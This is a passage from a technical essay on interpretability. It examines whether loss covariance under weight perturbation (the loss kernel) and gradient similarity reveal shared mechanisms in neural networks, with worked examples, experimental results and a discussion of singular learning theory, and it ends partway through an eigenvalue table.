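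With 7,500 independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated examples would typically be about ±0.012. But successive draws from one chain aren't independent. Where the loss is flat, each step removes only a fraction $\epsilon\gamma/2$ of the distance to the trained weights. That fraction is 10% for the ImageNet settings, so a perturbation fades in about ten steps. In the arithmetic experiment it is only 0.3%, and a perturbation lasts for more than 300 of the 800 steps that each chain keeps. If the sampler followed this update exactly, the arithmetic kernel rests on far fewer independent draws than its nominal 24,000.

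There is also no proof that SGLD draws from the intended distribution in a neural network. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that this assumption fails even for linear networks with two or more layers, because their loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher. The paper also tests five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which theory gives the exact rate at which the region of low loss shrinks as the loss threshold falls. The samplers recovered real information about that rate near a given solution, and the best was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Local sampling therefore has decent empirical support, but no theory yet explains why it works.

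### How loss covariance relates to gradients

For small perturbations $\Delta = w - w^*$, the loss on an example is approximately a constant plus the inner product of its gradient with the perturbation:

$$\ell_A(w) \approx \ell_A(w^*) + g_A \cdot \Delta.$$

Constants don't affect a covariance, so

$$K(A,B) \approx g_A^\top\, \Sigma\, g_B,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights under the probe distribution. To first order, then, the loss kernel is a gradient-similarity matrix in which some directions in weight space count more than others.

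Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, work out what $\Sigma$ is when $w^*$ is a minimum of the training loss and the loss around it is shaped like a quadratic bowl. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The probe distribution is then Gaussian, with

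$$\Sigma = (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

Along a direction with curvature $h$, the product of the two gradients is divided by $n\beta h + \gamma$, and the effect of this division depends on whether $n\beta h$ or $\gamma$ is larger.

If $\gamma$ is much larger in every direction, $\Sigma$ is close to $I/\gamma$ and $K(A,B) \approx g_A \cdot g_B/\gamma$. The loss kernel is then proportional to the plain gradient kernel, and the correlations are the gradient cosines. Sampling also becomes a way to do the random projection described earlier. Each draw changes the loss on an example by the inner product of the example's gradient with a random Gaussian vector, and one row of the projection matrix computes the same thing.

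If curvature dominates, high-curvature directions count for less. The two terms are equal at $h = \gamma/(n\beta)$, which was 200 in the ImageNet experiment and 60 in the arithmetic one. The loss causes most of the damping in directions with more curvature than that, and the Gaussian pull causes most of it in the others.

Damping steep directions matters a great deal for the eigenvectors. Suppose the map covers the whole training set and $G^\top G/n$ is a good approximation to the curvature. The loss kernel then has the same eigenvectors as $GG^\top$, but each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes

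$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta\lambda + \gamma}.$$

The table for the two-weight model had eigenvalues of 10 and 5. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 100$, this formula turns them into 0.091 and 0.048, which is still a ratio of nearly two to one. With $\gamma = 0.1$, they become 0.990 and 0.980, so close that a little sampling noise could mix their eigenvectors.

Statisticians knew this effect from much smaller models. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) studies the same covariance matrix for ordinary Bayesian models, without the Gaussian pull, and traces its use to 2002 work on how sensitive a model is to individual observations. When a model has few parameters, plenty of data and the right form, the number of clearly nonzero eigenvalues is about the number of parameters, and all of them approach 1. For example, when Iba fitted a two-parameter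 curve to the lifespans of 59 women in ancient Egypt, the matrix had two large eigenvalues and the rest were negligible. Iba also notes that the eigenvectors in such cases can be unstable and depend heavily on the particular observations. Neural networks violate the assumptions behind these results, but a weak Gaussian pull can still make the order of their eigenvalues nearly meaningless.

### When the gradients vanish

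The first-order formula gives zero if either gradient is zero, but the losses can still vary together. For a Gaussian probe distribution, Kreer and colleagues derive the next term,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_A\, \Sigma\, H_B\, \Sigma),$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the second derivatives of the losses on A and B, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose every prediction of the two-weight model were exactly right. All four gradients would be zero, and so would the gradient-similarity matrix. Now perturb the two weights independently with variance $\sigma^2$. If the first weight moves by $\delta$, the loss on A becomes $2\delta^2$ and the loss on B becomes $\delta^2/2$. Their covariance is $2\sigma^4$ and their correlation is 1. The losses on C and D don't depend on $\delta$, so their covariance with the losses on A and B is zero. The loss kernel therefore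 still has its two blocks, even though all the gradients are zero.

If two examples are each at their own minimum, any perturbation either raises their losses or leaves them unchanged, so the second-order covariance can't be negative. This may partly explain why Kreer and colleagues found few strongly negative correlations between images, although they suspect that their sampling settings were too coarse.

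In language models the change is less clear-cut because the loss never reaches exactly zero. As the probability of the right token approaches 100%, the gradient and second derivatives shrink at the same rate, so second-order effects matter only when perturbations shift the scores by about 1 or more.

### Influence functions and the case for sampling

The loss kernel also has a meaning in terms of training. Multiply the loss on example A by a number $\omega_A$ wherever it appears in the training loss, so that $\omega_A = 1$ is ordinary training. Differentiating the average loss on B under the probe distribution gives

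$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_w[\ell_B]}{\partial \omega_A}\bigg|_{\omega_A = 1} = -\beta\, K(A,B).$$

A positive entry in the kernel means that counting A slightly more would lower the average loss on B. With $\beta = 1$, Kreer and colleagues call the quantity on the left the *Bayesian influence function*. To first order, it equals the classical influence function with damping $\gamma$. Kreer and colleagues use it to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Adam and colleagues instead compute it for all pairs in one collection, including examples the network never trained on.

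Calculating the first-order formula at the trained weights requires inverting the Hessian, but Kreer and colleagues object that a neural network's Hessian usually has no inverse and is too large to compute. Sampling avoids the Hessian, includes the higher-order terms, and works at any point in training, not only at a minimum. Adam and colleagues add that many settings of the weights implement the same function, so a property of one setting may be an accident.

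A neuron that computes $v \cdot \max(0, ux)$ gives the same output for every input whether its weights are $u = v = 1$ or $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$. But for two positive inputs $x$ and $x'$, the inner product of the output gradients is $(u^2 + v^2)xx'$, which is $2xx'$ for the first choice and about $100xx'$ for the second. Switching from the first to the second therefore multiplies the neuron's contribution to the gradient-similarity matrix by about 50 without changing the network's behaviour.

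That criticism of gradient kernels is fair, but it partly applies to the loss kernel too. The Gaussian pull treats all weights alike, so the loss kernel also depends on how the network happens to split a product between $u$ and $v$. When the pull dominates, the factor of 50 returns. The kernel avoids this dependence only when curvature dominates, which is also when its leading eigenvalues are close together. Adam and colleagues hope that a version of the kernel defined for unlimited training data would avoid the problem, but nobody has defined one yet. The theory is more developed for susceptibilities, a related kind of covariance. Elliott and Murfet (2026) proved that estimates of susceptibilities converge to well-defined quantities as the amount of data grows.

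Retraining experiments give a practical test of whether sampling beats plain gradients. Kreer and colleagues retrained networks on 100 random subsets of the training data and measured how well each method had predicted the resulting losses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect rank correlation. For a small image classifier, the Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function, and consistently better than the inner product of gradients. For a language model with 14 million weights the order was different:

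| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The sampled version came last even with the best settings from a wide search. Kreer and colleagues blame immature sampling methods. They may be right, and the spread is large, but these results give no reason yet to expect loss covariance to beat gradients in language models. Predicting the effect of retraining is also a different task from finding shared mechanisms, so a method that does badly at the first could still do well at the second.

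### Addition and division modulo 97

Adam and colleagues first tried the loss kernel on the two-layer transformer mentioned earlier, which learned both addition and division modulo 97. They used the architecture from the original grokking experiments, except that each operation had its own set of tokens, and trained the model until it got every training example right. They then computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task, with $n\beta = 500$ and $\gamma = 30{,}000$.

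The covariances between an addition and a division were narrowly spread around zero. Those within each task were much larger, with some extreme values. This fits a theorem in the same paper, which gives a covariance of exactly zero for tasks that use separate weights. Adam and colleagues then mapped the examples, using $1 - R$ as the distance between each pair and applying UMAP, an algorithm designed to place points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. The map had one cluster for addition and one for division. A small third cluster contained the divisions of zero, which take almost no calculation because the answer is always zero.

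They also report that a single axis separates the tasks with an ROC-AUC of 0.931, meaning that a randomly chosen addition and a randomly chosen division fall in the right order on the axis 93.1% of the time. This axis is the first principal component of the average loss increases under perturbation. The score therefore doesn't measure the performance of the kernel's leading eigenvector, which is computed from how the losses vary together.

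The experiment shows that the kernel can separate two tasks without labels. It is weaker evidence that the kernel detects mechanisms, because the tasks also used different tokens, and therefore different embedding weights. Nearly any comparison sensitive to the tokens would have separated them too. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network carries out either operation, or whether it uses separate weights for the two.

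### Ten thousand images

Adam and colleagues' larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The classes come from WordNet, which arranges words in a tree, with terriers under dogs and dogs under mammals. They computed the kernel for 10,000 images that the network hadn't trained on, with $n\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 4{,}000$.

The map had animals on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. The animal side ran from dogs to other mammals, such as primates, and then to birds. To measure the match with WordNet, Adam and colleagues calculated how often each image shared a branch of the tree with its 30 nearest neighbours, compared with the rate for random pairs. Neighbours shared branches more often, and the effect was strongest for very specific classes and for branches at intermediate depth, such as a group of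 related animals.

The comparison with WordNet leaves out pairs of examples with the same label, because noise in the final layer makes their losses move together even in an untrained network. If those pairs were included, the match would mean little. Even without them, a measure of visual similarity would probably also match WordNet to some extent, because related animals tend to look alike.

In a further test, they gave 1,000 random training images the wrong labels and trained the network until it converged. The network had to memorise these images one by one, which requires more precise weights than learning a general rule, so perturbing the weights should change their losses more. The average loss variance was indeed higher for the mislabelled images, at 2.138 compared with 1.112 for the others. Ranking images by this variance detected the mislabelled ones with an ROC score of 95.8 out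 of 100. The mislabelled images also formed their own cluster on the map. But the ranking used only the diagonal of the kernel, so its score shows that loss variance is a good sign of memorisation and doesn't test the similarities between examples.

### One network, several maps

An image's neighbours change with the localisation strength $\gamma$. Adam and colleagues recomputed the ImageNet kernel at several values of $\gamma$ and again compared with chance how often neighbouring images shared an average colour or a WordNet category. At $\gamma = 100$, neighbours matched mostly in colour and other low-level features, and blue images had especially low correlations with orange ones. At $\gamma = 1{,}300$, the colour effect had mostly disappeared, and neighbours shared a category much more often.

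Both maps describe the same network with the same weights. The colour map isn't simply a mistake, because a network that recognises images does process colour, and two blue images may well share the weights that do so. It isn't clear why a lower $\gamma$ brings colour out. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1,300 to 100 allows perturbations up to about 3.6 times as large, which makes higher-order effects more important. It also lowers, from 65 to 5, the curvature above which the loss provides most of the damping. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

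The kernels were very similar to one another for $\gamma$ between about 900 and 1,500. The first-order formula predicts this agreement, because the correlations approach the gradient cosines and stop depending on $\gamma$ as $\gamma$ grows. The agreement therefore doesn't show that this range is correct. Adam and colleagues don't report how close their kernels were to the cosines, so a stable loss kernel may be mostly a compute-intensive estimate of the gradient kernel. The main ImageNet map uses $\gamma = 4{,}000$, where the formula predicts correlations even closer to the cosines.

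The similarity matrix also depends on when in training it is computed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the losses on "dog" and "sparrow" had a positive covariance. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the covariance became negative. Retraining without "dog" confirmed that the example helped with "sparrow" at first and then hurt. Kreer and colleagues suspect something similar in an image classifier, where their method gave lemons and oranges a positive correlation but EK-FAC indicated that oranges made lemons harder to recognise. Oranges may help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

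A network therefore has a family of maps, which vary with $\gamma$, $\beta$, the stage of training and the choice of weights to perturb. A group of examples that appears across a wide range of these settings is a better candidate for a shared mechanism than one that appears at a single setting. Anyone who presents a loss kernel should at least give the settings and show how changing them affects the result.

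### What the loss kernel costs

Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Most of the computation is running the network forward on every example at every draw, which for 7,500 draws and 10,000 images means 75 million forward passes. A gradient-similarity matrix needs only one forward and one backward pass per example. But the loss kernel needs very little storage, because the 75 million losses take up about 300 MB however many weights the network has.

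The method suits language models better than image models, because one forward pass over a text gives the loss on every token in it, while computing a separate gradient for each token would take far more work. Kreer and colleagues used this to compare individual tokens in a model with 2.8 billion weights, and found high correlations between words and their translations ("She" and "elle") and between numerals and their names ("3" and "three"). In a benchmark on models of about this size, sampling was roughly 100 times faster than EK-FAC, although it had been five times slower on the small image classifier. Their conference slides, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), give the current limits as about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens, and list the choice of settings as an open problem. Searching for good values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ can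 take longer than the final run.

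## When similar gradients mean a shared mechanism

The usual argument for gradient similarity is that if a network uses the same module on two examples, their gradients for that module's weights should be similar, and if it uses different modules, the gradients shouldn't overlap. Michaud and colleagues, who relied on this intuition, call gradient similarity a crude proxy for mechanistic similarity. The argument combines three claims:

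- Examples that depend on disjoint sets of weights have zero similarity.
- Examples with high similarity share a mechanism.
- Examples that share a mechanism have high similarity.

The claim about disjoint weights is a theorem, though its assumptions are demanding. The other two are rules of thumb with clear counterexamples.

### Disjoint weights

Suppose the loss on example A depends only on the weights $w_A$, the loss on B depends only on $w_B$, and no weight belongs to both sets. A's gradient is then zero outside $w_A$ and B's is zero outside $w_B$, so every term in their inner product is zero and the gradients are perpendicular.

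Adam and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the loss kernel, the covariance of losses under random changes to the weights. They assume that the whole training set splits into two groups, one depending only on $w_A$ and the other only on $w_B$. The training loss is then a sum, $L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)$. The squared distance from the trained weights is also a sum of one part for each set. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the probe distribution factorises:

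$$p(w) \;\propto\; e^{-n\beta L_A(w_A) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w_A - w_A^*\|^2} \;\cdot\; e^{-n\beta L_B(w_B) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w_B - w_B^*\|^2}.$$

So $w_A$ and $w_B$ vary independently, and a loss that depends only on $w_A$ has zero covariance with one that depends only on $w_B$.

The assumption about the rest of the training set matters because other training examples can make the loss kernel link two examples that have no weights in common. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss on A depends only on the first and the loss on B only on the second. The gradients of A and B are perpendicular, and they remain so if we add a training example whose loss depends on the sum of the weights. But the added example's loss stays low only if a rise in one weight comes with a fall in the other, so the sampler tends to move the two weights in opposite directions. If the training loss restrains each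 weight, and their sum, ten times as strongly as the Gaussian pull does, and the losses on A and B both rise with their weights, the first-order formula gives those losses a correlation of −0.48.

Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in disjoint weights. They cite polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Adam and colleagues suggest that mechanisms might separate cleanly only after a change of coordinates.

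The loss kernel can sometimes make that change by itself. Suppose A depends on $w_1$ and B depends on $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$. The cosine of their gradients is 0.6, and so is the correlation of their losses when the Gaussian pull dominates. When the training loss restrains both quantities ten times as strongly as the pull does, the correlation falls to 0.08, and with no pull it would be zero. This is an advantage over plain gradients, although a weak pull also makes the leading eigenvalues nearly equal. The kernel doesn't solve superposition, because no choice of coordinates can make three different combinations of two weights independent.

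Circuits give some idea of how much the weights used by different mechanisms overlap. Rai and colleagues found one circuit for arithmetic and one for naming the object in a given box, then tested each on the other task. On a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with the circuit's contribution removed scores 0, the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two tasks evidently need different mechanisms. Yet when they found a circuit for an equal mixture of both tasks, 28% of its connections also appeared in both single-task circuits. Overlap was also a poor guide to whether circuits for two variants of one task worked on each other's examples. The median overlap was 45% for pairs that failed in both directions and 54% for pairs that succeeded in both. A connection can contain many weights, so two tasks could use different directions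 within the same connection, but strictly disjoint weights seem to be the exception.

### Examples that share only an answer

If disjoint weights give perpendicular gradients, a nonzero inner product proves that two examples share some weights. But nearly all examples share some weights, including the weights that produce the final scores. Adam and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by running their sampler for ten steps on an untrained model. Although the model had learned nothing, they could recover every input's label perfectly from the losses alone.

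The unembedding explains how. Its contribution to the similarity of two examples is $(h_A \cdot h_B)(e_A \cdot e_B)$, where $h$ is the final hidden vector and $e$ is the error vector, the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the right answer. An untrained classifier with $C$ classes gives each a probability of roughly $1/C$. Working out the product gives

$$e_A \cdot e_B \approx \begin{cases} 1 - 1/C & \text{if A and B have the same label,} \\ -1/C & \text{if they have different labels.} \end{cases}$$

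For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, these values are 0.999 and −0.001. In many image classifiers $h$ has no negative entries, so $h_A \cdot h_B$ can't be negative either. The unembedding's part of the matrix then shows little more than which images have the same label. Random noise in the weights for "terrier" moves the terrier score in the same direction on every image, so the losses on all the terriers rise or fall together. Adam and colleagues observed this at some sampler settings and found that it could dominate the correlations.

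One remedy is to leave out the unembedding weights, as Michaud and colleagues did. This removes the largest source of the problem, but the answer still affects the gradients of earlier layers. If $U$ is the unembedding matrix, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden vector is $U^\top e$, and every earlier layer gets its error signal through this vector. In an untrained network, two examples with the same label have nearly the same $e$ and therefore nearly the same $U^\top e$, so noise in the last hidden layer alone should also be able to reveal labels. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) studies the patterns that classes leave in the features, error signals and gradients of every layer.

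Adam and colleagues instead prevented images with the same label from counting as neighbours when they drew their ImageNet map. The map of the untrained network then had almost no structure, apart from a few outliers that they didn't explain. A weak separation between animals and objects appeared by training step 710, and a cluster of dogs by step 1,388. This is good evidence that the network learned relationships between labels. But the rule changes only the map, so the same-label similarities still affect the kernel and its eigenvectors. The rule would also exclude too much in a language model, where all the cases of "time" after "Once upon a" have the same answer and are some of the most plausible examples of a shared mechanism.

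A more direct control is to compute the same matrix for an untrained copy of the network and disregard the similarities that also appear in it. Hanawa and colleagues made this kind of comparison for rankings of similar examples, but only as a minimum test that a similarity measure had to pass.

Weights that every example uses cause a similar problem. A *bias* is a number that a layer adds regardless of its input, so it acts like a weight on an activation that always equals 1. Its contribution to the similarity is therefore just the overlap of the error signals. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a small network that sorts news articles by topic. Only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the embedding were biases. Summed over training, their gradients were larger than those of all the other weights together,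 even though the biases changed much less. Leaving the biases out made the influence scores considerably better at finding training examples whose removal changed a prediction.

In the same network, the average cosine between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last, so a cosine of 0.2 would be high in the first layer but ordinary in the last. Yeh and colleagues concluded that early layers are better for tracing influence, because later layers contain more logic that all examples share. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the measure behind this conclusion, which compares the total size of a weight's gradients with how far the weight actually moves. It proves that including weights that score badly on this measure can improve influence estimates. The safest conclusion is that each similarity should be compared with the average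 for its layer, and that no general rule yet identifies which layers to drop.

### Similarity beyond the answer

Some experiments find similarity that a shared answer can't explain. In Hanawa and colleagues' merged-class test, gradient cosines usually matched examples from the same original class, although the labels no longer distinguished the merged classes. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether three bits of the input contained an odd or even number of 1s, so there were only two possible answers. Across 10,000 examples that the network solved almost perfectly, gradients were still more similar on average within a subtask than between subtasks. However, one bit of the input identified the subtask, so examples of the same subtask also shared part of their input.

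Shared input probably doesn't fully explain gradient similarity in larger models. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared gradients for 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The gradients were those of the small weight matrices that a common fine-tuning method adds to a model. The similarity of the sentences' input embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients, though many explanations other than shared input remain possible.

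Charpiat and colleagues proved that if a network has a single output and uses each weight only once, two inputs with identical output gradients must also have identical values for every activation that affects the output. Identical gradients therefore imply the same computation in these networks. But transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, and the gradient sums the contributions from all positions. Different activations can give the same total, so the proof doesn't apply to transformers. The theorem also requires exactly equal gradients, so it doesn't cover two examples whose gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

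### Examples that use the same matrix

Two examples can share a mechanism without having similar gradients. A single weight matrix contributes $(a \cdot a')(b \cdot b')$ to their similarity, where $a \cdot a'$ is the overlap of the two inputs to the matrix and $b \cdot b'$ is the overlap of the two error signals. If either overlap is zero, the matrix contributes nothing, even if both examples rely on it heavily.

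Suppose a matrix maps a two-entry input to scores for "Italy" and "France". The input is (1, 0) for text about the Colosseum and (0, 1) for text about the Louvre. The model gives the right country 90% probability each time, so the error vectors are (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). In a different model of the same form, the context "My favourite country is" has the input (1, 0), and the model gives each country 50%. One document continues with "Italy" and another with "France".

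| Pair of examples | Overlap of inputs | Overlap of errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum → Italy, Louvre → France | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Favourite country → Italy, favourite country → France | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The zero similarity between the Colosseum and Louvre examples is correct if a mechanism consists of particular directions in the weights, because the two facts are then separate mechanisms in the same matrix. It is a mistake if the mechanism of interest is a general skill of recalling locations. Other layers might still link the two examples, for instance if the same attention heads carry the landmark's name to the end of the sentence.

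The two continuations of "My favourite country is" are a clearer failure. The context is identical, so every step of the computation is too. With only two possible answers, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions in every layer, because anything that makes "Italy" more likely makes "France" less likely. Michaud and colleagues' filter removes this case, since a model can't give two continuations of one context more than 90% probability each. The empirical neural tangent kernel also avoids it by comparing outputs instead of losses. Neither method helps with the Colosseum and the Louvre, where the inputs don't overlap.

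Two examples can also have opposite errors when the model is confident on both. Suppose a matrix maps a single input, +1 for a man's name and −1 for a woman's, to scores for "he" and "she". If the model gives the right pronoun 90% probability both times, the errors are opposite, but so are the inputs. Each gradient is the product of the error and the input, so the signs cancel and the cosine between the gradients is 1.

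If we add a second input entry with the same value $c$ to both examples and set all the weights it passes through to zero, the entry has no effect on the output. But it changes the overlap of the inputs from $-1$ to $-1 + c^2$, so the gradient cosine is 0 when $c = 1$ and −0.6 when $c = 2$. This happens because a gradient includes the effect of moving an unused weight away from zero. An activation drops out of the comparison if the neurons it feeds have no effect on the output, but not merely because the weights into those neurons are zero.

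This may also be why Michaud and colleagues had trouble grouping cases of induction in their early experiments. The same attention heads copy "sat" in one text and a random string in another, but the copied tokens have different vectors and the right answers have different error signals. In the matrices that do the copying, the overlap between the vectors and the overlap between the error signals can then both be small.

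### The same function with different similarities

Rescaling a neuron's weights can change the inner products of its gradients without changing its function, and the cosines can change too. Consider one unit with a two-entry input $x$, a weight vector $u$ and an output weight $v$:

$$f(x) = v \max(0,\, u \cdot x).$$

Set $u = (c, 0)$ and $v = 1/c$ for some positive $c$. The output is $\max(0, x_1)$ whatever $c$ is. Now compare the inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, which both have an output of 1. The gradient consists of $vx$ for the entries of $u$ and $u \cdot x$ for $v$, which gives the following values:

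| $c$ | Gradient at $(1, 2)$ | Gradient at $(1, -2)$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 1) | (1, −2, 1) | −0.33 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1, 2) | (0.5, −1, 2) | 0.62 |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.67, 3) | (0.33, −0.67, 3) | 0.91 |

For the same function, the two inputs' gradients can point in opposed or nearly identical directions, depending on how a product is divided between two layers. Computing a separate matrix for each layer helps in this example, because the cosine is −0.6 for the first layer and 1 for the second, regardless of $c$. But in a layer with many units, each unit can have its own $c$, and the layer's cosines can change with these values. Transformer weights can be rescaled in the same way. For example, multiplying an attention head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 does not change the head's output.

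The objection is weaker in practice because training influences the value of $c$. *Weight decay*, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the smallest value of $c^2 + 1/c^2$, which occurs at $c = 1$. The similarities within one trained network may therefore be reasonably comparable, but they still depend on a convention of training as well as on the function the network computes.

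Charpiat and colleagues point out that *natural gradients* would remove the dependence. These use the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which describes how quickly the model's predictions change in each direction in parameter space, so $g_A \cdot g_B$ becomes $g_A^\top F^{-1} g_B$. But the Fisher matrix of a neural network usually has no inverse, and adding a constant to its diagonal to make it invertible brings the dependence back. The results so far aren't encouraging either. In Hanawa and colleagues' merged-class test, the version with the inverse Fisher matrix found the right original class only 18.0% of the time, less than half as often as raw inner products. Cosine similarity with the inverse Hessian scored 65.9%, also below plain cosines.

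### The reply from singular learning theory

Adam and colleagues look for a solution in *singular learning theory*, which studies models where many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, up to a possible logarithmic factor. For a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$.

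Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that $\lambda$ doesn't change when one rescales the weights or makes any other smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. For example, doubling every volume turns $\pi\varepsilon$ into $2\pi\varepsilon$, but the exponent of $\varepsilon$ is still 1. The volume changes at every value of $\varepsilon$, and the exponent is invariant only because it describes the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0.

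The loss kernel lacks that limit. Adam and colleagues hope for a *population* version, based on unlimited data, that would have the same invariance as $\lambda$ and that the ordinary kernel would estimate. For simple models whose curvature matrix $H$ has an inverse, an obvious candidate is $g_A^\top H^{-1} g_B$, which stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates at a minimum. Neural networks have no such inverse, and for them the population kernel has been conjectured but not defined.

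Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which averages over many settings of the weights, whereas ordinary training produces just one. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is still a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

Sampling is also a practical problem in large models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. With the standard strength of Gaussian pull, the sampler moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull. A loss kernel computed with the standard pull would therefore partly describe a different model. With the stronger pull,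 it would reduce to gradient similarity, including its dependence on scale.

Ji and colleagues avoided this by confining the perturbations to a region where the predictions stay the same. They also measured each perturbation relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. This suggests a partial fix for rescaling, because multiplying a whole matrix by 10 then makes no difference. For the unit above, measuring changes relative to the length of each weight vector gives a cosine of −0.33 for every $c$. The fix doesn't cover units within a matrix that scale differently. It makes the similarities consistent, but not uniquely right, because another definition of size would give another number.

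### Shared sensitivity to weight directions

None of these objections affects what the entries of the matrix literally measure. Choose any full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_P$ in weight space, each of length 1. Then

$$g_A \cdot g_B = \sum_{k} (g_A \cdot d_k)(g_B \cdot d_k).$$

Each term is positive if moving the weights along that direction raises both losses or lowers both, and negative if it raises one and lowers the other. The entry is the sum of these terms, so it can be zero because two large terms cancel, for example when the gradients agree strongly in the attention layers and disagree strongly in the MLP layers. For small perturbations, the loss kernel measures the same thing, except that directions count for more when the sampler moves further along them.

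Two examples with a high entry are therefore sensitive to the same directions in the weights, at the network's current scale. Adam and colleagues similarly describe their kernel as showing functional correlation, not causation, and recommend it for finding hypotheses to test. Sensitivity does seem somewhat connected to mechanisms. Ji and colleagues measured how sensitive Pythia-1B's predictions on a bracket-matching task were to the weights of each of its 144 attention heads and MLP layers. They also measured how much the predictions changed when they removed each component's output. Between successive training checkpoints, changes in the two measures had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. However, much of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, and they compared components of the network, not pairs of examples.

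## What the leading eigenvectors represent

In the ideal case, a gradient-similarity matrix consists of blocks. Each group of examples has similar gradients, and the gradients of different groups are perpendicular. Suppose a group has $m$ examples, every gradient in it has length $\ell$, and every pair has a cosine of $c > 0$. The vector with 1 for each member of the group and 0 for everything else is then an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

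$$\lambda = \ell^2\big(1 + (m-1)\,c\big).$$

The group's other $m-1$ eigenvalues all equal $\ell^2(1-c)$, and their eigenvectors describe differences between its members.

The main eigenvalue grows with the size of the group, the similarity of its members and the length of their gradients. Length matters most, because doubling it quadruples the eigenvalue. For gradients of length 1, a loose group of 1,000 examples with cosines of 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 100.9, while a tight group of 20 examples with cosines of 0.9 has an eigenvalue of 18.1. The loose group comes first, although the tight one looks much more like a single mechanism. With 200 examples instead of 20, the tight group would have an eigenvalue of 180.1 and come first, even though the network hadn't changed. A leading eigenvector therefore represents something that is common in the chosen examples and has a strong effect on their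 losses, but it needn't be important to the network or easy to interpret.

One group can also produce several leading eigenvectors. Suppose 100 examples form two subgroups of 50, with cosines of 0.8 within each subgroup and 0.4 between them, and a separate group has 15 examples with cosines of 0.9. The three largest eigenvalues are 60.2, 20.2 and 13.6. The first two eigenvectors both describe the 100 examples, so anyone who looks only at those two will miss the group of 15. Shi, Belkin and Yu proved in *Data spectroscopy* (2008) that this can happen with similarities based on the distance between data points, especially when groups differ in size or shape. For the same reason, *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) advises against clustering with the eigenvectors of a raw similarity matrix.

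### Five examples in two groups

Real groups are rarely exactly perpendicular. Suppose that three examples continue a numbered list and two close a bracket, and that their gradients have these cosines:

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Bracket 1 | Bracket 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List 1** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **List 2** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **List 3** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
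| **Bracket 1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Bracket 2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without the similarity of 0.1 between the groups, the two largest eigenvalues would be 2.6 for the lists and 1.6 for the brackets. With it, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Bracket 1 | Bracket 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
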